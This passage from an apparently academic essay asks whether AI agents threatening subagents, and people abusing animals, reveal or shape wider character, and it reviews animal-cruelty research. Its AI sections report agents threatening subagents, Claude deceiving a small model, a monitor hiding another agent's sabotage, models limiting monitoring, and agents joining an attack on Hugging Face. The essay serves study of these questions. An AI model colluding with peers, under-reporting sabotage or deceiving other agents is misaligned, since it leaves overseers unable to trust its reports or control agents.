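These cases all concern the risk to a person's character from mistreating an artificial victim. Experiments on whether abusing robots or simulated victims changes people would therefore test premise 3 for humans. They would be weak evidence about AI agents that abuse other agents, because AI agents change by different means.

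### AI agents as perpetrators

People change involuntarily as they act, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people are using it. An agent can threaten a subagent a thousand times without altering a single weight, and if the operator then deletes the conversation, the threats have no effect on the next one. Most models are in this respect like Regan's torturer, who forms no habit and would be unusual among people. Mistreatment can shape an AI only if something carries its effects forward, either in the text that the model reads or in its weights.

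An agent's own messages can shape its character within a single conversation. A model chooses each new message based on all the text in its context, including its own earlier messages. If several of those were threats, another threat is a natural continuation, and a sharp reply to the user may be one too. This tendency exists because language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, though developers can train a model to resist it.

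Unlike a human habit, this effect doesn't require the model to have made the threats itself, since a forged record of them would have the same effect. It also ends with the conversation unless something preserves it. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a note that threats make the test-writing agent work faster could lead to more threats the next day with no change to the weights. Deleting the note would end its influence. The harm to humans is limited to conversations that contain the record. In Claude Code, a subagent doesn't receive the main conversation, so it would not pick up a bullying manner from there unless the main agent put some of it into the instructions.

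Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. In its basic form, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average. Let *A* be the difference between the two, and let *η* be a small number that sets the size of each step. Let *g*<sub>threat</sub> be a list with one entry for each weight, showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of the threat. After an attempt that contained a threat, the part of the update due to the threat is

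change in weights = *η* × *A* × *g*<sub>threat</sub>.

If the attempt scored above average, threats become more likely. The same change also affects everything else that depends on those weights. Take a harmful act toward a human in some other conversation, and let *g*<sub>harm</sub> be the corresponding list for that act. For a small step, its log-probability changes by approximately

*η* × *A* × (*g*<sub>threat</sub> · *g*<sub>harm</sub>),

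where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a toy model with only two weights, suppose that *g*<sub>threat</sub> is (3, 1) and *g*<sub>harm</sub> is (2, −1). The product is 6 − 1 = 5, so rewarding the threat also makes the harm more likely. If *g*<sub>harm</sub> were (−1, 3), the product would be 0 and the harm would be unaffected, at least to a first approximation.

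Nozick's puzzle has a fairly precise counterpart here. Even if a model distinguishes perfectly well between a subagent and a user, it uses the same weights in both cases, so the product is not guaranteed to be zero. It is not guaranteed to be positive either. The lists also change during training, so a calculation at the start would not settle what happens after thousands of steps, and a developer would have to run the training to find out.

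A threat in training can also make the model gentler. If the grader marks the attempt below average, *A* is negative and the same update makes threats less likely. The effect of this kind of training depends on the attempt's score, so practice alone does not make a model cruel in the way Aquinas worried it makes people cruel.

That complicates the shaping claim for training that merely tolerates mistreatment. If a grader ignores threats and they don't help with the task, attempts with threats score no better on average than attempts without them, so the training has no systematic tendency to increase them. Tolerance then makes a model worse only compared with training that penalises threats. But if threats do help with the task, a grader who ignores them in effect rewards them.

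A later model can also learn mistreatment from transcripts. Developers often train new models on text that earlier ones produced, and some agents' messages end up on public websites that developers later collect. This training requires no grader. A developer might keep only the transcripts in which the code passed its tests, without checking whether the lead agent had threatened its subagents. If it had, the next model would learn to make threats as well as to program, while the agent that made them would be unchanged. How much the later model learns probably depends on how many such transcripts it sees and what surrounds them. A threat quoted in a report that condemns it may teach something different from the same threat presented as an example to follow.

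If mistreating other agents changes an AI agent's character, the party that can prevent the change is usually the developer, not the agent. The agent would have a Kantian duty to itself only if it had the kind of will that can be under a duty, and whether it does is unsettled. The developer's position is simpler. On Svoboda's definition, if a developer owes it to users not to endanger them, and training agents in mistreatment makes them more dangerous, then the developer would have an indirect duty regarding how its agents treat each other. It could fulfil this duty by training agents to be civil to everyone or to distinguish more sharply between agents and people. The second option leaves people open to mistreatment whenever a model mistakes a person for another agent, which can easily happen when it sees only text.

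## The view that conduct toward AI agents stays separate

Some AI agents may already distinguish sharply between other agents and people. Suppose a manager agent threatens to delete a subagent unless it finishes writing some tests. If the manager sees the subagent as a mere program and the threat as a way to get better output, it isn't trying to hurt anyone. The threat may not have a victim either, because deletion might take nothing from the subagent. The subagent would stop running at the end of the task anyway, and the weights it shares with every other copy would survive. According to the target-specific view, this manager is no more likely to harm a customer than one that asks politely.

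On average, people treat machines and humans differently. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people are less prosocial and less morally engaged with artificial agents than with human partners, although their behavior showed about as much trust in both. But a difference in averages doesn't make the two kinds of conduct separate, because the people who treat machines worst may also be the ones who treat humans worst.

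### Robots as tools

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should think of robots as servants they own. Her definition of a robot includes software, such as a digital assistant that listens and talks. In her view, people can abuse a robot only as they can abuse a car or a piano, by damaging it wastefully. She holds that people have obligations regarding robots but not to them, which is close to Kant's view of animals.

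Bryson writes that cruelty is greatest when people dehumanise those in their power and so lose their empathy for them. She does not take this as a reason to avoid practising cruelty on robots, because dehumanisation requires a human victim. She thinks the danger to people comes from treating machines as persons, which devalues real humanity, uses up time and attention that people need from each other, and lets companies and armies blame their machines. An agent that treated subagents as tools and people as people would be making the distinction that Bryson wants humans to make.

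Bryson's argument depends on what builders make, however. She says they are obliged to build robots to which owners owe nothing, with backed-up memories, replaceable bodies and no capacity to suffer. In a 2016 update to the 2015 blog post *clones should not be slaves*, she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject and concludes that nobody should manufacture one. It is unsettled whether the developers of language models have followed this advice. She also assumes that a robot can't mind frustration unless someone programs it to. That assumption fits hand-written software better than it fits a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by frustrated people.

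Prescott (2017) replies in *Robots are not just tools* that a robot can be both a tool and a companion. Subagents are a plausible example, since a manager agent uses them to get work done but does so by asking, explaining and complaining, much as it would with a human colleague.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object to Kate Darling's comparison of social robots to animals, which she used to argue for protecting the robots. ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary of their 2018 article, lists some features they think animals and robots share. People become attached to both and can train both, and both can help or injure people. But Johnson and Verdicchio consider the comparison a misleading guide to what people owe robots, because animals suffer and robots don't.

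They also doubt that cruelty to robots would spread to people, for reasons the philosopher John Danaher discusses in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a blog post that quotes the article at length. Like Nozick, who asked about butchers, they point to farmers and abattoir workers, who use violence on animals without turning it on people. If cruelty to humanoid robots did spread, a government could restrict the design of robots instead of people's conduct, by requiring robots to look less human and show no signs of suffering. That solution isn't available for animals, which would suffer whatever they looked like.

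A developer could similarly redesign AI agents to communicate through forms with fields for the task, the files and the deadline, which would leave little room for threats or pleas. If mistreatment spreads because the victim seems human, this might be an easy way to stop the spread.

Danaher is not persuaded by Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that robots can't suffer, which he thinks they mostly assert. Nobody can observe another being's suffering directly, so he argues that behavior is the best evidence of it, and that a robot that consistently behaved like a sentient animal should have the same moral status as the animal. Language models are a hard case for this test because they learned to express suffering from the words of people who did suffer. Danaher also doubts that redesigning robots would work well, since people attribute minds to almost anything that displays agency. But he agrees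 with Johnson and Verdicchio that the comparison with animals can't establish whether cruelty to robots spreads. That question needs evidence about robots, which he expects to be hard to get because violence has so many causes.

### What the agent believes

Bryson, Johnson and Verdicchio write about people who deal with machines. If an AI agent makes the threats instead, the defence that there is no victim is relevant to its character only if the agent believes there is no victim, or if something in the model functions as that belief.

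Cassel and colleagues recorded a case in which conduct toward an AI agent seems to stay separate. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to build an experiment that would falsely promise a small model a donation to a charity of its choice. Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue" and went ahead. Its concern generally rose with the size of the model it was experimenting on. The false promise alone would reveal little about how Claude treats anyone it believes can be wronged.

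An agent that is unsure whether subagents can suffer has a weaker excuse for mistreating them. A hunter who thinks there is a 5% chance that a shape in the bushes is a person is reckless to shoot, even if it turns out to be a deer. Bryson discusses a similar argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends erring on the side of caution about which beings have minds. She answers that caution has downsides too. Her reply is fair when deciding whether to spend money on a robot, but an agent usually loses nothing by leaving out a threat.

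*Consciousness Cluster*, a study of models that claim to be conscious, reports that GPT-4.1 denies being conscious, while Claude Opus 4.6 says that it may be. If both models meant what they said, it would be harder to excuse Claude than GPT-4.1 for threatening a copy of itself, because Claude would think the copy might be conscious too.

The same words can also have different purposes. An agent might threaten a subagent because it expects threats to produce better work, because it is playing a role, such as a tyrannical boss in a training exercise for managers, or because it wants to hurt the subagent. An agent using threats as a technique should drop them once polite requests work as well, and one playing a role should stop when the prompt no longer asks for it. An agent that wanted to hurt the subagent would continue even if the threats slowed the work down. The purpose may also matter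 in training. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea: a developer tells the model during training that an unwanted act is allowed, so that the model is less likely to carry the behavior into other situations.

Threats are not a very reliable way to improve a model's accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, put threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" before 570 multiple-choice questions. Compared with a neutral prompt, the threats cut GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2% but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89.4% to 90.7%. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, then threatened to wipe four models' environments and terminate them, while also telling them to reason step by step. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in all four, including GPT-5-nano. Gemini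 2.5 Flash Lite became slightly less accurate, and its answers became 31% longer, which made it more expensive to run. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite and rude prompts and found mostly insignificant differences.

These were small or older models answering exam questions, and threats might work differently on agents that write code for hours. An agent could also sincerely believe in a technique that doesn't work.

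An agent that threatens subagents simply because threats get results could also threaten a human contractor who is late with a delivery, unless something restrains it, such as concern for people or a rule against threatening them. The target-specific view is right only if this restraint is unrelated to how the agent treats other agents.

### What the model represents

One objection to the target-specific view is that a model may represent threats to subagents the same way it represents threats to people, whatever it says about the moral status of subagents. Models learn to write threats from text in which people mostly threaten other people. To write a good threat, a model has to draw on what it has learned about fear, power and punishment, and it may draw on the same knowledge whether the recipient is a program or a person. The opinion that subagents can't suffer may then have little influence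 on what the model does.

Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that how models treat each other may have little to do with how likely they think it is that the recipient is a moral patient. They also cite research in which a model's internal representations of emotion concepts drove its behavior in a somewhat human-like way.

The drop in GPT-5-nano's score under threats may not support the objection, because flattery lowered its score too, to 78.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 70.9% with the neutral prompt, 64.2% with threats and 60.5% with flattery. As Dobariya and Kumar point out, a human expert can consciously ignore an empty threat, and GPT-5-nano apparently couldn't. But both models may have been reacting to any strange preamble, not to danger. And a model that is sensitive to threats it receives isn't necessarily malicious when it makes them.

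Representing a threat as a threat also does not make an agent cruel. A novelist can use everything she knows about threats to write a convincing kidnapper without being a danger to anyone. The important question is whether the cause of an agent's threats to subagents also influences how it treats people.

Researchers could begin by giving an agent the same task twice, describing the recipient of its messages once as a subagent and once as a human contractor. If the agent threatened only the subagent, that would be weak evidence for the target-specific view, because the developer might have trained the agent not to threaten people. The common cause could then remain and produce other kinds of harm.

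For a more decisive test, researchers could compare a model's internal activity when it threatens subagents with its activity when it makes firm but civil requests, and find a pattern that distinguishes the two. They could then suppress that pattern in tasks where the agent might harm people, for example by hiding a defect from a customer. If harm to people fell, and suppressing a random pattern of the same strength had no such effect, threats to subagents and harm to people would have a common cause. If harm to people stayed the same, the target-specific view would be much more plausible. Cassel and colleagues mention interpretability, introspection and counterfactual experiments as ways to find out whether models' regard for each other is genuine, but they did not use these methods.

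*Consciousness Cluster* provides some indirect evidence against a complete separation, because training a model to talk differently about AI minds changed how it talked to people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it says it is conscious and has feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. Afterwards it was more likely to say that AI systems deserve moral consideration, and it expressed empathy toward humans more often. But the training concerned the model's own mind and not its treatment of other agents, and the researchers warn that what models say about their preferences doesn't always predict what they do. The result also doesn't show that training a model to be contemptuous of other agents would make it less kind to people.

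### Why more regard is not simply safer

If an agent's conduct toward other agents and toward people does come from a common source, developers might want agents to care more about each other. Cassel and colleagues argue that both too little and too much regard for other agents may carry risks. An agent that thinks monitoring or shutdown harms other agents may have a motive to shield them from it.

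This matters most when one model checks another's work, a common arrangement in AI control, which is research on keeping models safe even if they are working against their operators. Suppose a monitor notices 90% of another agent's acts of sabotage and reports all of them. If concern for the other agent led it to keep quiet about a fifth of what it noticed, the share of sabotage that went unreported would rise from 10% to 28%. Concern for other agents can also interfere with the operator's ordinary work, as when agents in the experiments by Cassel and colleagues gave up computing time that their own jobs needed.

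There is some evidence that the worry is realistic. In experiments, models have protected other models against their operators' wishes. When a simulated user invited the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in *Consciousness Cluster* to contribute to a proposal for monitoring models' reasoning, the model sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It did this openly, though, and the researchers did not see it subvert any task.

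The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to interpret. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part. Cassel and colleagues quote an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. But the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves, in which case they weren't being altruistic. Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has shown empirically that concern for other agents' welfare is linked to collusion in current models.

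Less regard could be dangerous too, since agents that fail to cooperate can get into escalating conflicts even if none of them is misaligned. But an agent doesn't have to be loyal to other agents to treat them decently. An auditor can be polite to the accountants and still report that money is missing. Developers could train agents not to threaten or sabotage each other without training them to resist another agent's shutdown. They would have to test whether a model that learns to be civil to other agents also becomes reluctant to report them.

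## Whether cruelty to animals predicts violence against people

Since the 1960s, researchers have been testing whether people who are cruel to animals are more likely than others to be violent toward people, which is a human version of the signal claim. Unlike the ratings of the man who beat his girlfriend's cat, this research can use criminal records. It shows how well people's treatment of victims of low standing predicts their treatment of other people, though it can't settle how AI agents behave.

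### From Macdonald's triad to two hypotheses

In 1963 the psychiatrist John Macdonald published a paper on 100 patients who had entered a Colorado psychiatric hospital after threatening to kill someone. He mentioned that his very sadistic patients shared a childhood history of cruelty to animals, setting fires and wetting the bed. The remark is easy to miss, according to McGill University, but the three behaviors became known as the Macdonald triad, and clinicians still use them to assess how dangerous a patient is.

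Parfitt and Alleyne (2018) review the evidence for the triad in *Not the Sum of Its Parts* and find it weak. Macdonald's patients had all made threats, but they had not necessarily acted on them, and people who threaten to kill may differ a lot from people who kill. Macdonald later looked for the triad among people who had committed homicide and reported in his book *Homicidal Threats* that he found no statistically significant association with any of the three behaviors.

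Other researchers got mixed results. In a 1966 study of 84 male psychiatric patients, 23 of the 31 who had faced charges for a violent crime had shown some or all of the triad, compared with 15 of the other 53. But a 1984 study of 206 sex offenders produced no compelling evidence that the triad predicted adult violence. Only four of the men had shown all three behaviors, too few to show much either way. Bedwetting fits oddly in the triad, since it is involuntary and usually has a medical cause. Most later research has examined cruelty to animals separately.

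There are two competing explanations of how cruelty to animals might be related to violence against people. According to the graduation hypothesis, people start by hurting animals and go on to hurt people, as Tom Nero does in Hogarth's prints. If this is right, the cruelty should come first. It should also be linked specifically to violence, so someone who tormented animals as a child should be more likely to commit assault but not particularly likely to shoplift.

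According to the deviance generalisation hypothesis, cruelty to animals is one of many antisocial acts that share the same causes, such as a violent home or a callous temperament. If so, the cruelty may come before violence against people, after it or at about the same time, and it should predict theft roughly as well as assault.

Both hypotheses predict that animal abusers are more violent than other people, so evidence of that link can't decide between them. They differ over the shaping claim. If the graduation hypothesis is right, stopping a child from tormenting cats makes later violence less likely, whereas if deviance generalisation is right, the child stays about as dangerous as before, as the ruthless models did when a filter blocked their abuse of other agents.

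Psychiatrists have adopted parts of both ideas. In 1964 the anthropologist Margaret Mead argued that a child who tortured or killed an animal might be starting on a long career of violence, which is close to the graduation hypothesis. Jegatheesan, Enders-Slegers and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence*, credit her with influencing the American Psychiatric Association to add animal cruelty to its diagnostic manual in 1987. But the manual lists cruelty as a symptom of conduct disorder, alongside stealing, vandalism and setting fires, which fits deviance generalisation.

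### Animal abusers and their neighbors

Arluke, Levin, Luke and Ascione compared animal abusers with their neighbors in a 1999 study. They searched the files of a Massachusetts animal protection society for people prosecuted between 1975 and 1986 for intentionally hurting an animal, for example by beating, stabbing or burning it. They found 153, all but seven of them male. They chose 153 people from the same neighborhoods with no recorded cruelty complaint, matched for age, sex and socioeconomic status. They then looked up both groups in the state's criminal records.

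Gullone (2011), in *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework*, gives most of the results, to which the table adds ratios and differences.

| Record of | Animal abusers | Neighbors | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 37% | 7% | 5.3 | 30 points |
| Property crime | 44% | 11% | 4.0 | 33 points |
| Public disorder | 37% | 12% | 3.1 | 25 points |
| Any other offence | 70% | 22% | 3.2 | 48 points |

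The abusers were 5.3 times as likely as their neighbors to have a record of violence, a large difference for a study that matched people this closely. But they were also more likely to have a record of every other kind of crime, as deviance generalisation predicts, and they had significantly more arrests for drug offences.

Although the ratio is highest for violence, the table doesn't establish a special connection between violence and animal cruelty. In percentage points, the gap is slightly larger for property crime. The ratio for violence is also imprecise, because only about 11 of the neighbors had a violent record. Its rough 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.7 includes the ratios for property crime and public disorder.

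The study may also exaggerate the overall link. A man already known to the police is probably more likely to be prosecuted for beating a dog than a man with a clean record. People matched by neighborhood and social class may also differ in other ways that matter, such as how much they drink or whether their parents beat them.

The study provides no evidence that cruelty to animals came first, as graduation requires. Parfitt and Alleyne point out that the researchers had no criminal records from before the age of 17, so they couldn't tell whether someone's violence had started before or after his cruelty to animals.

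### What violent offenders remember

Much of the evidence for the graduation hypothesis comes from asking prisoners about their childhoods. In *Animal Cruelty*, Merz-Perez and Heide (2004) used interviews and criminal records to compare violent and non-violent inmates of a maximum-security prison. 56% of the violent offenders said they had been cruel to animals as children, compared with 20% of the non-violent ones. Among 117 men in a South African prison, the figures were 63% for those who had committed crimes of aggression and 11% for the rest.

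*Animal Abuse and Youth Violence* (Ascione, 2001), a bulletin for the US Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention, reviews studies of this kind. It concludes that between one in four and nearly two in three violent adult offenders have a history of animal abuse.

Prisoners' accounts of their childhoods are an unreliable source for such figures. A violent man may exaggerate his childhood cruelty to suit his reputation, or hide it to get parole. Asking parents instead doesn't solve the problem. In a Canadian survey that the OJJDP bulletin describes, boys aged 12 to 16 reported being cruel to animals 3.8 times as often as their parents reported it, and girls 7.6 times as often.

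A more basic objection is that cruelty to animals is fairly common among people who never become violent. Emily Patterson-Kane and Heather Piper raised it in a 2009 critique, and Patterson-Kane (2017) restates it in *The Link*. Under the usual broad definition of animal abuse, surveys of ordinary men often find that about 30% have committed it at least once, and some find that most have. By comparison, the rates among violent offenders are not clearly unusual. A study of 354 serial murderers found a history of childhood animal cruelty in 75 of them, or 21%, which is lower than the 30% often found among ordinary men.

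The comparison depends heavily on how cruelty is defined, though. In a large American survey, 1.8% of adults reported ever having been cruel to an animal, as did 5% to 13% of teenagers in four European studies. Next to those figures, the murderers' 21% is high. It presumably counts only cruelty that somebody had written down, so the true figure could be higher. Without a comparison group that answered the same questions, we can't know how unusual the murderers were.

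Most serial murderers in that study still had no known history of cruelty to animals, and neither did most violent offenders in many other samples. This can happen even when cruelty strongly predicts violence. Suppose 5% of the people in the Massachusetts neighborhoods had abused animals, and the rates of violence in the table applied to everyone there. Abusers would be 5.3 times as likely as their neighbors to have a violent record, but 78% of the people with violent records would never have abused an animal.

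Even a real predictor of a very rare crime is almost useless for identifying who will commit it. Suppose one man in 100,000 becomes a serial murderer, and 21% of these men were cruel to animals as boys, compared with 5% of other men. A boy who was cruel to animals would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of becoming a serial murderer.

### Violence or crime in general

In a 2013 meta-analysis of 19 studies, Glenn Walters tested whether animal cruelty is linked specifically to violence. Fourteen of the studies compared violent prisoners and patients with non-violent ones. The violent group was significantly more likely to have a history of animal cruelty, which seems to favor the graduation hypothesis. In the other five studies, however, cruelty correlated about as strongly with non-violent offending as with violent offending, both in male samples and in samples of both sexes.

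The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because violent and non-violent prisoners differ in many other ways, probably including how many crimes they have committed. Suppose every crime, whoever commits it, has a 20% chance of being violent. Someone who has committed one crime then has a 20% chance of having committed a violent one, while someone who has committed ten has an 89% chance. Prolific offenders would therefore be overrepresented in the violent group. If they were also more likely to have hurt animals, cruelty to animals would be more common in that group even though it had no special connection with violence.

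Following people over time avoids some of these problems. Walters (2013), in *Testing the direct, indirect, and moderated effects of childhood animal cruelty*, used data on 1,336 young offenders, 1,154 of them male, whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly for the Pathways to Desistance study. At the first interview, researchers recorded whether each participant had ever been cruel to animals. After adjusting for age, race, sex and early behavior problems, Walters found that cruelty predicted offending in the next ten rounds of data, but it predicted crimes committed for money just as well as aggressive ones. Walters considers this inconsistent with the idea that cruelty to animals desensitises people to violence or prepares them for it.

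These participants were already offenders, so the study can't show whether cruelty predicts who will become one. *Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland* (Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen, 2024) instead analysed a nationally representative survey of 5,674 pupils, most of them 15 or 16 years old. About 5% said they had hurt an animal on purpose. Pupils who had bullied others, and those who had committed more kinds of property crime, were more likely to have done so. Violent offending, which included fighting, assault and carrying a weapon, was not significantly associated with animal abuse once the researchers had adjusted for the other behaviour. Each additional kind of violent offence multiplied the odds of animal abuse by 1.06 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.24).

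Violent Finnish pupils may still be more likely than others to hurt animals. The analysis in effect compares pupils who have done similar amounts of bullying and stealing, and tests whether violence helps further in predicting animal cruelty. Pupils who get into fights often steal as well, so this adjustment could remove most of a real association. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show which behavior came first.

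The bullying result is probably the most interesting one for the signal claim. Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen emphasise that victims of bullying are less powerful than the bully. Cruelty to animals may therefore be better evidence of how someone treats weaker people than of whether he fights his equals. If AI agents were similar, an agent's abuse of subagents would be more reason to worry about how it treats users who depend on it than about how it treats operators who can switch it off.

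Some police data do suggest a special connection between animal cruelty and violence against people. Gullone cites figures from the Australian state of Victoria for 1994 to 2001, in which offences against people made up about 8% of offences among all alleged offenders, but 25% among alleged animal abusers. If cruelty were just a sign of general criminality, the two shares should have been about the same.

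Domestic violence could explain part of this difference. The OJJDP bulletin describes a study in which 54% of 100 battered women in a shelter said their partner had hurt or killed a pet, compared with 5% of 117 women who had not suffered such violence. According to Gullone, these men often hurt the animal to hurt or control the woman. In such cases, as with the girlfriend's cat, both harms are part of the same abuse, so an observer can infer little from them about people who hurt animals for other reasons. It is still important for vets and social workers to know about the connection.

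### Which comes first

Few studies have observed the order that the graduation hypothesis predicts. In a study of children with conduct problems, the children first hurt an animal at a median age of six and a half, according to their parents. The OJJDP bulletin stresses that this is earlier than bullying, vandalism or setting fires. But in Gullone's account of the same research, the median age for fighting was six, so aggression against other children seems to begin about as early as aggression against animals. These are medians for whole groups and don't show which came first in any one child.

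Even a long study can fail to show whether cruelty to animals came before violence against people if researchers ask about the cruelty too late. Pacific Standard's *Does Being Cruel to Animals as a Kid Predict Later Criminal Behavior?* describes research by Kelly Knight, Colter Ellis and Sara Simmons, based on a survey that followed a representative sample of American families from 1977 to 2004. In the late 1980s, interviewers asked one generation, then aged 24 to 30, about violence in their relationships. In 2003, interviewers asked 547 of them whether they had been cruel to animals as children. Those who said yes were more likely to have been violent toward a partner.

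This finding supports the graduation hypothesis only if people remembered their childhoods accurately, since they reported the cruelty about 15 years after the violence. Only about 3%, or roughly 16 people, reported any cruelty. These people were also more likely to have been victims of a partner's violence. The graduation hypothesis gives no reason to expect that, but growing up in a violent home could plausibly lead to the cruelty, the violence and the victimization.

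Official statistics can't yet show whether cruelty to animals leads to violence against people, although the FBI began collecting data on animal cruelty in 2016 partly to find out. Beirne and Lynch (2023), in *On the Geometry of Speciesist Policing*, object that the FBI's database records incidents but doesn't follow offenders over time, so it can't show what they did next. Trends in the database are also hard to interpret, because recorded cruelty incidents rose from 1,156 in 2016 to 10,985 in 2020 while the number of states reporting rose from 17 to 43.

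Beirne and Lynch also cite an analysis in which only 8% of the cruelty incidents from 2018 and 2019 involved any other crime, which they take as a sign that cruelty and violence don't go together much. This is weak evidence because the analysis counted only crimes within the same incident. A man who starved his dog in March and assaulted his brother in June would appear in the database as two unrelated incidents. In a Massachusetts study that checked each person's whole adult record, 70% of the animal abusers had committed some other offence.

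### Callousness as a cause or a result

In the study of 1,336 young offenders, Walters found that hostility toward other people and callousness statistically accounted for at least part of the link between cruelty to animals and later crime. Callousness here means a lack of guilt and concern for others.

This result fits deviance generalisation if callous people are more likely both to hurt animals and to commit crimes. But it also fits Kant's argument that cruelty to animals dulls people's sympathy and so makes them more likely to harm other people. Correlations can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose callousness has a correlation of 0.4 with cruelty and 0.3 with offending. The correlation between cruelty and offending will be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 whether cruelty makes people callous and affects crime only in that way, or callousness causes both.

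Cruelty to animals predicts theft as well as assault. This counts against the idea that people who hurt animals become used to violence in particular, but it doesn't rule out Kant's view, because a person who became more callous in general might steal more as well as hit people more. Walters concludes that cruelty may be part of a causal chain that leads to crime, although not specifically to violence.

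*The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship* (2024) describes a third account, the antecedent lifestyle hypothesis, which combines the other two. It holds that cruelty to animals and bullying both come from a fearless temperament, callousness and an antisocial attitude, and that in some cases cruelty or bullying contributes to later delinquency. This seems plausible but is harder to test, because if cruelty contributes only in some cases, a study that finds no effect on average doesn't refute it.

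The evidence for shared causes in childhood is better. Gullone reports a study in which 75% of aggressive criminals said they had suffered repeated and excessive abuse as children, compared with 31% of non-aggressive criminals and 10% of men who were not criminals. In the survey of American families, parents who had been violent toward a partner were more likely to have children who reported cruelty to animals 14 years later, but parents who had themselves been cruel to animals were not. A violent home thus seems to matter more than a parent's example of how to treat animals, although the sample included so few parents who had been cruel to animals that the survey could easily have missed an effect.

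Shared causes don't fully explain who hurts animals. *Factors that distinguish aggression toward animals from other antisocial behaviors* compared animal abusers with other offenders in a community sample of 384 people. The two groups had similar social backgrounds, but the abusers had less empathy for animals and lower self-esteem, and as children they had more often seen someone harm or kill an animal. In the Finnish survey, pupils who thought that hurting animals was fun, or that the animals deserved it, were 19 percentage points more likely to have hurt one than pupils who felt sad about it.

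This gives the target-specific view some support. Two people can be equally antisocial toward humans but differ in whether they hurt animals, because they regard animals differently. Both cruelty to animals and its absence are therefore weaker evidence of how someone will treat people, since some people who are dangerous to humans are fond of animals, and some who hurt animals simply think animals don't count.

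### Why a non-specific marker can still be useful

Defenders of the link between cruelty and violence don't need the graduation hypothesis. Gullone argues that animal abuse is one form of antisocial behavior, and that people who show one form usually show others. She therefore expects cruelty to animals and violence toward people to occur together. She wants police and doctors to treat animal abuse as a warning that other crimes may be taking place in the same home. When a child hurts animals, it may also be a warning that the child is a victim of abuse.

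Her argument is convincing, but a sign of many different problems can still be useful. Doctors take patients' temperatures even though many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, a social worker who learns that a man has beaten a dog has reason to ask about his children, whether or not people who beat animals are also more likely to steal cars.

The marker is most useful when the social worker knows little else about the man. If she already knows he has been convicted of assault and burglary, his cruelty to the dog may add almost nothing. The research is divided on how much it adds. Cruelty still predicted later crime among the young offenders after Walters adjusted for early behavior problems. In Finland, animal abuse had no clear association with violent offending after the researchers adjusted for bullying and theft.

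Some acts of cruelty are also much more informative than others. The most common victims in the Finnish survey were fish, lizards and frogs, and 58% of the pupils who had hurt an animal had done so only once or twice. Patterson-Kane suggests separating such cases from deliberate, repeated and severe violence, especially against pets. Few people in the general population commit such violence, but those who do are more likely to have psychological abnormalities and to be dangerous in other ways. The correlation between cruelty to animals and violence against people also appears stronger among them.

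Repetition matters even among children who already have serious behavior problems. In a study of 177 boys at psychiatric clinics, a single year's report of cruelty to animals did not distinguish boys with conduct disorder from boys with a milder diagnosis, but three years of reports did, as the statistical defence of character traits predicts. Over those three years, cruelty was reported at least once for 29% of the boys with conduct disorder and 13% of those with the milder diagnosis. In a study of 261 prisoners that Parfitt and Alleyne describe, the only two factors associated with later violence against people were repeated childhood cruelty to animals and the number of siblings a prisoner had.

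The evidence that people progress from hurting animals to hurting humans is considerably weaker than the evidence that animal cruelty is a warning sign. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* notes that support for this progression has come from small, unrepresentative samples, and that larger datasets have not confirmed it. Campaigners have begun to accept this too. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty’s Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) still presents cruelty as a sign that people in the home may not be safe, but says most research treats it as one of several antisocial behaviors rather than a first step toward violence.

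The human evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim that mistreatment reveals wider character. People who abuse animals are more likely to harm other people, and this seems to be mostly because the same temperaments and violent homes produce both kinds of harm. Cruelty to animals may also make some people more callous, but these studies can't settle that because none of them changed how anyone treated animals.

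## Whether harming lesser or simulated victims changes people

Most people who torment animals choose to, so it's hard to tell whether the cruelty changed them or they were callous already. Better evidence comes from people who harm animals or simulated victims for reasons such as a job, an experimenter's instructions or the rules of a game. If they then treat other people worse, that would support Kant's premises that cruelty dulls sympathy and that dulled sympathy endangers people.

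### Slaughterhouse work

Upton Sinclair wrote in his novel *The Jungle* that Chicago slaughterhouse workers, who cracked animals' heads all day, seemed to "get into the habit, and to practice on their friends". Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested this idea in 581 rural US counties from 1994 to 2002 by checking whether crime in a county rose when its slaughterhouses employed more people. Because this method compares each county with itself, lasting differences between counties, such as location, can't explain any link. They also adjusted for factors including unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men.

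For comparison, they used five other industries: steel forging, truck trailers, metal parts for vehicles, sign making and industrial laundries. Jobs in these industries tend to be routine and badly paid, and some are about as dangerous as slaughterhouse work, but none of them involve killing animals.

The first results supported Sinclair. The researchers combined several crimes into one scale for arrests and another for crimes reported to the police. An average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, raised the arrest scale by about 3% and the report scale by about 4%. None of the five comparison industries had a statistically significant effect on either scale.

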